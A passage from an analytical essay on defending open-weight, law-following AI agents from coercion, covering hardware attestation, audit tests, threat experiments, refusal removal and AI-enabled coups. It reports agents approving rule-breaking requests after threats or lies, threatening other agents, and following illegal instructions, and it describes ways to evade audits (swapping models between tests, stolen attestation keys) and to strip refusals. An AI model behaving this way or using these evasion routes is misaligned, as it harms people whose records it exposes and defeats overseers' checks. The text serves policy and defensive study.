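To learn what the city's computers are running, an outsider needs evidence from the hardware. Some processors can keep a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that they encrypt with keys the machine's operator never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed result is called an attestation.

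Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which need their own attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's version shows that the chip is genuine and in its protected mode, while a separate attestation covers the state of the software. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), the central limitation was still that this protection covered only one GPU at a time. The Blackwell paper, from August, describes protection across several linked GPUs, which the largest open models need.

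The attestation also has to cover the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the protected software calculates the weights' fingerprint once at startup. For each answer, the software then signs a record that ties together the weights, the fixed instructions, the input and the output.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies these tools to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications, a case much like the benefits office. An auditor sends the agency's machine a fresh random number and receives a signed report. The auditor checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement matches an approved version, and that the report includes the random number, which stops the agency from reusing an old report.

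The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever approved the version, and whoever can physically reach the machine. In October 2025 researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that it uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to extract secret keys, including those that sign attestations. The attacker can then run AI models without the protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the equipment for TEE.fail, and for a similar earlier attack, at under $1,000. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media.

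A gang that can reach the city only over the internet can't carry out this attack. The director might, if the machines are in her building. The $1,000 is little compared with the $1,000,000 the list is worth to her. The city could instead run the agent in a data centre that another organisation controls. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent work that ties an attestation to a particular registered machine in a secured data centre. The director would then need help from someone at the data centre, and outsiders would have to trust the people there.

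Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. Such a proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or the input. But Bicakci thinks these proofs still require far too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights.

### Instructions, tools and permissions

An agent running the inspected weights can still do harm if it is given the wrong instructions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that altered instructions reached users of xAI's Grok three times in 2025, through rogue employees or bad updates. The attested record therefore has to cover the agent's instructions and tools as well as its weights.

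Publishing the instructions in full would help a gang practise. Grant applicants could similarly tailor their proposals to known scoring rules, so Bicakci keeps the rules secret from them but lets an auditor verify which rules the agency used. The city could likewise show its instructions to an auditor and give everyone else only a fingerprint of the instructions.

Permissions are harder to cover, because many are database settings outside the protected environment. Attesting the agent doesn't show who else can open the records, or whether a second agent on another machine has the same access. It also doesn't show that the agent behaves well, since an approved model that doesn't reliably refuse to break the law may pass every check and still hand over the records.

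### Comparing answers with the published model

If the city offers no attestation, outsiders can still compare its agent's answers with those of the published model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same 25 prompts to two models and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They counted how often two answers had the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. If answers from the same model match each other more often than they match the other model's answers, the two models probably differ.

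With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, this test detected compressed or watermarked versions a median of 77.4% of the time. The researchers also ran it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, and it flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needed only one answer to each of 100 ordinary prompts. They scored each answer by how predictable its words were for the trusted copy, and ranked it among 100 of the trusted copy's own answers. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread out evenly. The test reliably detected hidden instructions meant to defeat a model's refusals, and detected harmful fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 examples. It mostly missed copies compressed only slightly. Ordinary prompts make it harder for a dishonest operator to recognise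 the test and send those prompts to the genuine model, but the researchers did not try the test against an operator who knew how it worked.

Honest operators also run the same model in different ways, for example at different temperatures or with different default instructions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allowed for this variation and replaced 10% of a service's answers with another model's. With 200 requests, adapted versions of the two earlier tests had no measurable chance of detecting the substitution. The new test, which looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give, detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. It flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which it caught no more than 7% of the time in one setting, even with 400 requests.

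Other tests look for changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that could detect a single step of fine-tuning from one token of output and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach returned those probabilities, and every method they tried had trouble detecting LoRA, a cheap and common form of fine-tuning.

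The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describes a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model produces. When comparing a model altered by a single training step with an unaltered one, the test rated the altered model as more suspicious 87% of the time. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services, and a provider's public log confirmed one of the changes.

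### Would a change confined to refusals show up?

These experiments mostly used compressed, fine-tuned or substituted models, so they don't show whether the tests would detect a copy that differs only in its refusals. Fine-tuning often changes a model's outputs on material unrelated to the training. For example, Gao and colleagues trained a model on computer code and could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. But suppressing the refusal direction barely changed most models' scores on ordinary tasks, so a copy altered this way may be closer to the original than a previous release is.

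Smaller differences take many more requests to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that halving the difference doubles the number of requests needed in favourable cases and quadruples it in difficult ones. In a difficult case, if 200 requests are enough to detect one difference, a difference a tenth as large could take 20,000.

Some changes may not appear in ordinary answers. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) mixed harmful examples into fine-tuning data and found no sign of them in the models' text until they made up more than 7.5% of the data. Comparing the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning revealed the change when harmful examples made up 1%. Outsiders can't make that comparison because they don't have the city's altered weights.

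A better way to check whether the deployed agent's refusals have been removed is to ask it for something it should refuse, such as a fake recipient's file that the auditor has planted in the database. In the Combating Terrorism Center's article, one of the models stripped of refusals complied with 89% of requests. Two independent requests would expose a model like that about 99% of the time.

The director can get around this too. She could let the original model answer the public and send only her own requests to a stripped copy, which an auditor using the public channel would never reach. Or she could install the stripped copy for an afternoon between tests. Testing every day would narrow that gap, but with a 5% false-alarm rate it would also produce about 18 false alarms a year.

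Auditors could catch both tricks if the city kept complete logs, including the random seed (the starting number for the model's random choices) for each answer. They could rerun a sample of the director's requests on the published model with the same seeds and compare the results with the logged answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this kind of check with tests that compare only the overall pattern of answers. But the director has reason to prevent complete logging.

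### Agent IDs and certified chips

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any other agent that can't be verified to follow the law. An agent might prove that it does with an agent ID, a credential showing that it had reached a minimum score on tests of law-following.

The score applies to a particular set of weights, so an ID of this kind would have to include a fingerprint of those weights, and the hardware would have to attest that it had loaded them. Otherwise the director could give the old agent's ID to a replacement stripped of its refusals.

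O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest chips that would run only agents certified by a private or government body, much as Apple controls which apps people can install on an iPhone. Congress could then require the government to run its agents only on such chips. If the rule also applied to cities, it would stop the director from installing an uncertified model on the city's own machines. But the city would need a new certificate each time it fine-tuned the model on its forms.

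*The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and proposes building attestation into chips to make open models safer in general. Its suggestions include limiting how much computing anyone can do without attestation. Such limits would do little to stop people from removing refusals, because that takes so little computing. Older chips without the feature would also stay in use for years.

The agent IDs, certified chips and Bicakci's system for grants are proposals, but attestation is already on the market. Microsoft and Google sell protected computing in their clouds. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs language models under a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the instructions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (June 2025) noted that NVIDIA did not claim its protection could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

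### Before the threat and after it

Suppose the city runs its agent with attestation in an outside data centre. A gang can download the model, test it, calculate its fingerprint and ask the agent for a fresh report. More likely, the gang reads in the newspaper that somebody else has done so. Either way, it can learn before making a threat that the city is running the version that refuses.

Open weights let the gang test the exact file that the fingerprint identifies. With a closed model, attestation could show only that the city was still running the same model as last month, and the gang could test that model only through the developer's service.

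But the city could install a stripped copy on Thursday, before the gang's threat expires on Friday. Attestation would reveal the swap but not prevent it, so the gang could still gain by frightening the director into changing the model.

To prevent this, the city could restrict database access to agents with an approved attestation and let an outside auditor decide which versions to approve. NVIDIA's chips already do something similar, releasing the keys for a protected session only after the attestation is verified. The table shows how much the gang could learn from each arrangement and what the director could still do under it.

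| Arrangement | What outsiders can know before a threat | What the director could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and signature only | Which file the developer released | Run any other model |
| Comparing answers | That the public channel probably served a similar model during the test | Swap models between tests, or use a stripped copy for her own requests |
| Attestation on the city's machines | That the approved model was running when the machine signed the report, unless someone has stolen the signing key | Install another model, or steal the key and forge reports |
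| Attestation in an outside data centre | The same, with less risk of forgery | Install another model, which a new report would reveal |
| Database access that depends on attestation, with an outside auditor approving changes | That the agent with access to the records is the approved one, if the auditor and data centre are honest | Persuade the auditor, or reach the records without the agent |

The auditor could also announce every change two weeks before it takes effect. Like the time lock on a bank vault, this would prevent the director from meeting a Friday deadline even if she wanted to. The delay would hold up urgent repairs, and a coercer would try to exploit any emergency exception. A safer exception would let the city switch the agent off at once and decide cases by hand, but not replace the agent. But those staff would need access to the records, and a gang could threaten them instead.

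## Coercers who can only send messages to the agent

The man looking for his former partner can send messages to the benefits agent but cannot alter it, and the same is true of a gang that threatens the city's computers from abroad. A stripped copy that they run themselves holds none of the city's records, so they have to frighten, persuade or trick the deployed copy. Their success depends on q, the chance that the deployed copy gives in.

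Open weights should help the city most against coercers who can only send messages. If public tests show that the agent keeps refusing, q falls, and if it falls below 2%, the gang in the earlier example stays away. But most of the tests described so far used ordinary requests, unlike those a coercer would send.

How an agent should treat threats is partly a design choice. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent never to give in to empty threats and always to give in to highly effective ones. Giving in to highly effective threats may be sensible for an agent that stands to lose only some money, but if the benefits agent made that exception to its refusal to break the law, it would invite serious threats.

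### How agents respond to threats

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent ask another to approve something that broke the rules. In the privacy cases, a company's operations agent asked for approval of features that violated EU data protection law, such as a dashboard that scored employees on their Slack activity. In other cases, the reviewing agent had to decide whether to approve software with a security flaw or a scientific report that departed from its registered plan.

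The researchers told some of the requesting agents to make threats and gave them the ability to carry out those threats. These agents could file complaints against the reviewer or damage the career of a named person, such as a young researcher whose tenure depended on the report. The reviewer received an alert each time, so it had reason to take the threats seriously.

Without pressure, reviewers approved about 8% of requests. Telling the requesting agent to make threats raised this by 5.7 percentage points, to about 14%, though some agents refused to threaten anyone. The rise was 15 points in runs where the agent made a threat and broke none of its other instructions, but those runs are not a fair sample. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 9.5 points. It fell to about 6 after the researchers also accounted for threatening agents being able to keep trying after a rejection, while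 ordinary ones had to stop.

Threats had no detectable effect in the privacy review, which most resembles a request for confidential records. Threats had the most effect in the code review, even though the reviewer's written policy was to ignore urgency and business pressure.

When reviewers turned down a request after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and wrote in 77% that it had no bearing on their assessment. They did so even when refusing put the named person at risk. In 13% of its rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

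No reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. The reviewers may have been persuaded by the arguments that came with the threats, or they may have given in to the threats and cited the arguments to save face. The agents that threatened most did not win approval most often. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these reviews and won approval 18% of the time, as often as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs.

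The requesting agents did much better when the researchers allowed them to lie. The table shows how much threats and lies changed each reviewer's approval rate, in percentage points, averaged over six requesting models.

| Reviewer | Threats, privacy review | Threats, all three reviews | Lies, privacy review | Lies, all three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 0 | +8 | +53 | +43 |
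| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 0 | +8 | +60 | +39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | −2 | +1 | −2 | +11 |

The open model resisted threats about as well as one of the closed models and less well than the other. The comparison included only one open model, so it doesn't support a broader conclusion.

The results for lies are worrying for the benefits office. An agent that believes a false story may conclude that the disclosure is lawful, in which case its disposition to refuse illegal orders doesn't apply. A man who fails to frighten the agent can write again and claim to be his former partner's doctor.

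Threats also worked much better when the agent had no rule to apply. In another experiment, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their principals, and one could threaten the other with a misconduct report or its principal with a bad review. Gemma accepted the threatening agent's preferred time in 79% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 73%, compared with 1% and 8% without pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 13%, and most of its negotiations ended without a meeting. The threatening agents were told not to compromise, so their stubbornness, rather than the threats, may explain part of the effect. Still, an agent can probably resist threats better when it has a clear legal duty to follow than when only its principal's convenience is at stake.

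An approval rate of 14% is far above the 2% that would deter the gang, but some of the violations were minor. In one, a software flaw made 25 invoices in 10,000 wrong by a cent. Handing a woman's address to a man who threatens the city is a much clearer violation, and agents may refuse it more reliably. On the other hand, these threats were to careers and records rather than to anyone's life.

### Deadlines, bosses and small fines

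Pressure at work often involves no threat. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. A regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took a week to deliver, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and took two days.

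When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. Mentioning a penalty could make them less obedient. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of obeying the command fell from 100% to 34%. The researchers compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents treated a new fine for late pickup as a price and came late more often.

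In other tests, the prompt stated the rule as a fact rather than a command. When it said that a manager had authorised any supplier, obedience fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. When it mentioned a board policy of cutting costs, obedience fell to between 0% and 4% in five of the models.

An urgent deadline lowered compliance with the rule the most. With a small fine, no model obeyed the rule more than 9% of the time. The researchers then added an instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request", which brought Qwen 3.5 Flash, an open model, back to 100%. The other nine open models ranged from 0% to 45%, and the two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, reached 40% and 12%.

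These figures may be too pessimistic for a benefits office. The certified suppliers were slow, so a deadline gave the agent a real reason to avoid them. Okamoto and colleagues also left out trials in which the agent named no supplier, although a careful agent might decline to choose. The individual percentages are also imprecise, because each combination had at most 25 trials.

Agents showed a similar weakness on a larger benchmark, MAC-Bench. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned privacy laws, security standards and other sources into 847 rules, and built simulated workplaces where breaking a rule made the task easier. The table gives the average share of rules that agents followed, with serious violations counting for more.

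| Pressure in the request | Three open models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99% |
| Claim of senior rank | 36% | 60% |
| Tight deadline | 51% | 73% |
| Personal appeal | 56% | 80% |
| Vague wording | 44% | 73% |

The open models did worse under every kind of pressure, though the groups overlap. When the request supposedly came from someone senior, the closed GPT-5 followed 40% of the rules and the open Qwen 3 8B followed 43%. Several of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

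Agents also break the law for their employers without much pressure. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) found that many models, both open and closed, followed illegal instructions to protect a company's interests.

An outsider can use a boss's authority only by posing as the boss. The city can make that difficult by labelling each message with the channel it came through and telling the agent that the director never writes through the public form. The city has less protection against an employee who has a real staff account but cannot change the agent's software, because the agent has good reason to believe her when she says that a list is urgent.

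### Practising on an identical copy

A gang with an open model can test messages on its own copy for as long as it likes, and nobody sees its failures. When it writes to the city, it can use the message that worked best.

Suppose the gang can think of 1,000 approaches. The agent always refuses 999 of them but gives in to one 60% of the time. A gang that picks an approach at random has a 0.06% chance of success. With a $1,000,000 prize, its expected gain is $600, so it won't spend $20,000 on the threat. If it first tries all the approaches on its own copy of the model, its chance rises to 60% and its expected gain to $600,000. The agent is the same in both cases, and a public test that weighted every approach equally would show a reassuring compliance rate of 0.06%.

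Practice can also persuade a gang to give up, if it tries everything it can think of and finds no gap in the refusal.

Gaps are still common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. It also reports that attacks hidden in material an agent reads, such as a document an applicant uploads, became less successful between May 2024 and August 2025. Attackers with only ten attempts still succeeded fairly often.

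An approach that works on the gang's own copy of the model may still fail against the city's agent, because the gang has to guess how the city has set it up. The set-up can greatly affect how well a model follows rules. When Zhao and colleagues put GPT-4o under combined pressure, it followed 72% of the rules as a single agent and 38.5% in a hierarchical team.

The gang could still rehearse to some extent if the agent ran on a closed model, as the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 mentioned earlier showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that open models can reveal flaws in similar closed models, where flaws are harder to find directly because the provider is watching. But the gang would be less sure of success than if it had practised on a copy of the agent's own weights.

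The city can practise on that file too. In the example, trying each of the 1,000 approaches ten times would take 10,000 trials and leave only about a one in 10,000 chance of missing the weak one. Universities and newspapers can join in, and unlike the gang they have reason to report what they find. But the gang may think of a 1,001st approach, and it needs only one serious gap that the defenders have missed.

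When the city finds a gap, it can retrain its own copy so that the gang's copy no longer matches. If the city keeps the new version private, outsiders can neither practise on it nor confirm that it refuses. If the city publishes it, anyone can check the repair and look for the next gap. Other offices may keep running the old version, and a gang that has found one approach that works can use it against all of them.

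### Checks the coercer cannot practise against

The city can publish the model and still keep a filter on its own servers that inspects outgoing messages, limit how many files the agent may open in an hour, and have a clerk approve unusual disclosures. Downloading the weights does not give a gang access to any of these safeguards.

Suppose the gang has an approach that works on the model 60% of the time. If the city's private checks stop 90% of those successes, the gang still has a 6% chance of succeeding, worth $60,000, and it goes ahead. If the checks stop 97%, the chance falls to 1.8%, worth $18,000, which is less than the threat costs.

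Simple checks might catch many violations. In the purchasing tests, agents mentioned the regulation in 96% of their explanations for breaking it, so a second program reading those explanations could have flagged them. Asking agents to double-check their choices also helped. Many that had chosen an uncertified supplier switched, while most that had chosen a certified one kept it. One weak model, GLM 4.7 Flash, tended to do the opposite.

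A gang might find an approach that also gets past such checks, even without seeing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that monitoring works less well against attacks designed to defeat it, and that human reviewers tend to trust AI systems too much.

Restricting access is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. When the agent handles a message from the public, the database could give it only the file of the person who has logged in. Even if the man fully persuaded the agent, he couldn't get his former partner's address unless he had also stolen her login. The agent needs wider access for other work, such as looking for duplicate claims, but the city can run that work separately from the public channel.

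Outsiders can't test private checks, so these checks are less convincing to a sceptic than a published model. But a gang that has practised on the published model at home still can't know whether its messages will get past the private checks until it tries them on the live system, where each failed attempt may alert the city and leave evidence for the police.

### Which outsiders openness deters

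Open weights make the refusal more credible to a careful gang if the model has withstood hard public testing, including threats, false stories and urgent appeals. The city also needs private checks or access limits in case the gang finds an attack the testers missed. If the model has passed that testing and these protections are in place, the gang has good reason to leave the agent alone. Most of the models in these experiments would not withstand such testing, and publishing the weights of one would let the gang safely work out how to beat it on its own copy.

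Open weights matter less when the coercer never examines them. The man searching for his former partner is unlikely to run thousands of trials, and he may threaten the agent without knowing that it doesn't give in. If somebody posts a working approach online, he can copy it without any skill. The city can read the same post, so much depends on whether it responds before he tries the approach.

The mass threats described earlier, at $20 a message, are the hardest to deter through the model alone. Even very rare successes make them worthwhile, and no test of a model's refusals is likely to rule those out. The city therefore has to rely mainly on limiting what the public channel can reach.

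### Threatening the people who run the agent

An outsider who believes the agent won't give in may write to someone else, such as the city's system administrator, who can install a different model.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that she would give in to a threat, and a 90% chance that replacing the agent would then get the gang the records. The gang's chance of success is 27%, worth $270,000, however firmly the agent refuses. Open weights make this route slightly easier, since she could download a stripped copy instead of making one.

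The independent auditor described earlier, who stops 99 out of 100 replacements, would reduce the gang's chance to 0.27%. The threat would then be worth $2,700, much less than the $20,000 it costs. The auditor also protects the administrator if the gang knows about the audits beforehand, so the city has reason to announce that no single employee can change the model or export the database. If she can still do either alone, an outsider who frightens her gains the powers of the agent's owner.

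## Owners, thieves and others who hold the weights

The director of the benefits office can change the model without frightening anyone. She can order a different one, have her staff fine-tune the current one, or rewrite its instructions. In the earlier example, replacing the agent cost her $10,000 and worked nine times in ten, so she expected to gain $890,000 from a list worth $1,000,000 to her. An agent that obeyed would give her the full $1,000,000. The refusal therefore costs her $110,000, or 11% of the list's value, and $100,000 of that comes from the risk that the replacement fails.

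A more reliable refusal would not raise that figure. Open weights may even speed her up, because she can learn from public test results that asking the agent again is a waste of time.

She may not need a new model. The agent refuses to list the recipients who campaigned against the mayor because the request makes its purpose clear. If she instead asks for the names and addresses of all recipients, supposedly to announce new payment dates, the agent has little reason to refuse. She can then compare them with the campaign's membership list herself. To prevent that, the city would have to limit who can export records.

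### Owners with a respectable reason

Some owners want to remove refusals for reasons unrelated to crime. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for soldiers. US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might refuse as unsafe. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. Of the public models, 23 refused more than half. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5%.

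The researchers then suppressed refusals in one of their own models, a military version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, from 3.0% to 69.5%. The paper's conclusion reports that figure as the drop in refusals, but refusals fell slightly more, from 96.7% to 29.0%. The model's scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

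Stronger suppression reduced performance much more. A version that answered 93% of the questions lost 14% on military tasks. With still stronger suppression, the loss reached 34% and the model answered only 83%. The researchers therefore regard suppression as a stopgap. They would rather train military models without any examples that teach them to refuse such questions, while keeping other safeguards, such as those protecting personal information.

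The researchers consider all 221 questions legitimate. To defend against a terrorist group, soldiers may need to know how it operates, and a law-following agent should tell them. The researchers removed an overcautious refusal to discuss violence, which is different from a refusal to break the law. They did not test whether the altered model would also carry out illegal orders.

The 14% loss is mildly encouraging for the city because it suggests that an owner may struggle to make an agent both fully obedient and fully competent by suppression alone. But the owner can also start from another model. EdgeRunner's third military model, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7% of the questions.

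The study also suggests why a law-following agent should refuse as few lawful requests as possible. If the benefits agent often refuses them, the director has a respectable reason to replace it, even if her real motive is that it won't break the law, and her staff may be glad to help.

### Thieves and people who download stripped copies

Theft matters mainly for closed models, and a stolen copy, like a downloaded one, comes without the city's permissions. But the city may have a file worth stealing even if it started from an open model. For example, it may have retrained its agent in private after somebody found wording that got past the refusal. A thief who takes the new version can practise getting past its refusal while the city still believes no outsider can.

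A stolen staff login is a worse loss. The thief could use it to give database access to a copy of the model that has the same skill as the city's agent but has had its refusals removed. If a login costs $5,000 to obtain and yields the records one time in ten, the thief's expected profit on records worth $1,000,000 is $95,000. That figure is the same whether or not the city's own agent would refuse to help. The city could lower it by requiring attestation for database access, because the thief's copy could not produce a valid report.

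Downloading a copy that someone else has stripped of its refusals takes almost no skill, but the downloader has to trust that person, who could have added a backdoor or a secret loyalty. If the copy runs on a private computer, the downloader bears most of that risk.

A copy of the model with its refusals removed becomes the city's problem if the person who downloads it works there. A contractor frustrated that the city's agent turns down lawful requests might install a popular copy of this kind because it gets through more cases. The contractor doesn't want to break the law, but a later director who does will already have an agent that obeys. The city can catch the change by repeating its refusal tests after every installation.

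### What a removable refusal still does

An obedient agent carries out an illegal order as soon as the director types it. If the agent refuses, she has to find another model, get it installed and give somebody a reason for the change. Some people who would type the order won't take those extra steps.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument about people who might seize control of a country. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they expect many would-be usurpers to be opportunists, who act only if they happen to be in a position to succeed. They add that a safeguard is harder for leaders to remove if it barely reduces productivity, because the leaders then have no good excuse for removing it.

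The extra step also leaves evidence. A director whose agent disclosed the records could say she had worded an instruction badly. That is harder to believe if she had replaced an earlier agent the morning after it told her the disclosure was illegal. The evidence is useful only if she can't delete it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use that would count as federal records, and automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies.

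Replacement also takes time, which matters if the director wants the list before an election. She may need help too. Suppose each person she involves has a 20% chance of reporting her, independently of the others. A report stops the plan and costs her the equivalent of $1,000,000 in lost career, legal fees and punishment. She spends the $10,000 whether or not anyone reports her.

| People who have to keep quiet | Chance that nobody reports her | Her expected gain |
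|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $890,000 |
| One | 80% | $510,000 |
| Two | 64% | $206,000 |
| Three | 51% | −$37,200 |

The plan no longer pays when it involves three people, but open weights can reduce the number of people required. If she needs an engineer to strip the model, an administrator to install it and a manager to approve it, she expects to lose $37,200. If she can download a stripped copy, she doesn't need the engineer and expects to gain $206,000. Almost all of the difference comes from involving one fewer person, because she saves only about $200 on the stripping itself.

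These figures overstate how well the safeguard works, because the director will choose people who are loyal to her and can keep the others ignorant. An administrator who thinks he is installing a routine update has nothing to report. The city can make such ignorance less likely by requiring anyone who installs a model to check its fingerprint against an approved list.

### Coups staffed by obedient AI

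A would-be dictator has the same problem as the director on a much larger scale, because a coup needs the cooperation of so many soldiers, police and officials. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and Forethought thinks their refusals probably prevented something worse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a coup could become easier if AI comes to outperform top human experts in fields such as military planning and hacking. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them, someone could build secret loyalties into those systems, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

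If a model's weights are published, a usurper who wants obedient officials might not need the developer's cooperation. When a government rents a closed model, its leader has to persuade or force the company to weaken the model's refusals, and the company's staff may object or tell outsiders. Forethought notes that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. With an open model, a few government engineers can weaken the refusals without telling the developer. Forethought also suggests that companies require several people's permission before anyone uses a model without safeguards, but a company cannot impose this rule on people who run their own copies.

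The developer may be a weaker check than this implies. Forethought's policy article says that government contracts often require companies to keep no data, in which case the company may not see what its model is doing. A leader who gets rid of the developer still needs people to supply the computers, connect the agents to police or military systems, and remove the staff the agents replace. Each of these people could object, like those in the director's plan.

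In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson suggests that 10% of a country's military AI could be enough for a usurper if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed by convincing everyone in the armed forces that everyone else has already accepted the new leader. Plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. Soldiers who dislike the coup then keep quiet because each thinks resistance would be hopeless.

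This is a serious problem for refusal as a safeguard. An agent that declines to take part in a coup and then does nothing is one of the 90% that the coup can do without. The usurper can leave those agents alone and remove the safeguard from only the tenth that the coup needs. Refusals would do more good if people heard about them, since news that most agents had refused would make the coup look less certain to succeed. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. An agent would then have to do more than refuse, and a false alarm about a coup could itself be dangerous.

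Publishing weights also works against usurpers in one way, because it gives opposition parties, courts and newspapers the same model, so no small group has exclusive use of it. Forethought wants developers to share AI that is good at planning and political strategy as widely as possible, ideally with the public, but would limit military capabilities to a few government bodies.

An open model that trails the best closed ones by several months is probably good enough for someone planning a coup who wants AI to serve as obedient clerks and police. It doesn't help someone whose plan depends on having better AI than everyone else, because everyone else has the open model too. Publishing the weights therefore makes the first kind of coup somewhat easier and does little to prevent the second, unless the published models are close to the best that anyone has.

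### Duties on people who hold or use lawless agents

Where a refusal is easy to remove, the law can make removing it riskier. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest duties for people at four stages and give a sample rule for each.

| Activity | Sample rule | Whom it might reach in the city's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an agent | Take reasonable care that it follows the law | The original developer, and perhaps whoever strips the model |
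| Possessing an agent | Do not knowingly possess one that is not law-following, apart from listed exceptions | The thief and the downloader |
| Deploying an agent for others to use | Strict liability (liability without proof of fault) if it is not law-following | The city, and perhaps a website that hosts stripped copies |
| Using an agent | Liability for knowingly using one that is not law-following | The director |

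The rule on possession fits open weights worst. In the tests described earlier, most general-purpose models broke rules often enough that a strict reading of the possession rule could cover ordinary models as well as stripped ones. Researchers also need stripped copies to study how refusals work, and the police would rarely know what somebody keeps on a private computer. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that strict limits on possessing powerful agents could also create risks.

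The rules on deployment and use are more promising, because a public office leaves records and has a budget, staff and auditors. People who were harmed could sue afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court might award punitive damages against a reckless developer, and that Congress could let people sue the federal government, without its usual immunities, for harm done by its lawless agents.

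They don't think lawsuits are enough, because lawless behaviour may be hard to detect, its victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm, and the person responsible may have no money. They also want agents, especially those doing government work, to pass a test of law-following before deployment. That requirement would stop the director only if it included a new test, backed by attestation, whenever the model changed.

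Courts could also cancel the legal effect of a lawless agent's actions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that judges could set aside government directives that such an agent issued, as they already do with other unlawful official acts. If the director used a stripped copy to cut off her critics' benefits, a court could restore the payments, but it could not undo the disclosure if the copy had also given her a list of names.

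### What the law already requires

Some existing laws apply even though they don't mention AI. The director's disclosure is illegal whichever model makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Wisconsin statute that makes it a crime to take possession of computer programs or data without authorisation. The statute seems to cover a thief who steals closed weights, but not someone who downloads a published model with the developer's permission. O'Keefe and colleagues also think that American tort law may already treat using a lawless agent as careless to some extent, much as an employer can be liable for hiring someone with known dangerous tendencies.

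The European Union's AI Act has rules for people who modify models, but they don't cover most cases where someone removes a model's refusals. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If computing made up the whole cost of a $100 million model, the threshold would be about $33 million, whereas removing the refusals from the largest Llama 2 model cost less than $200.

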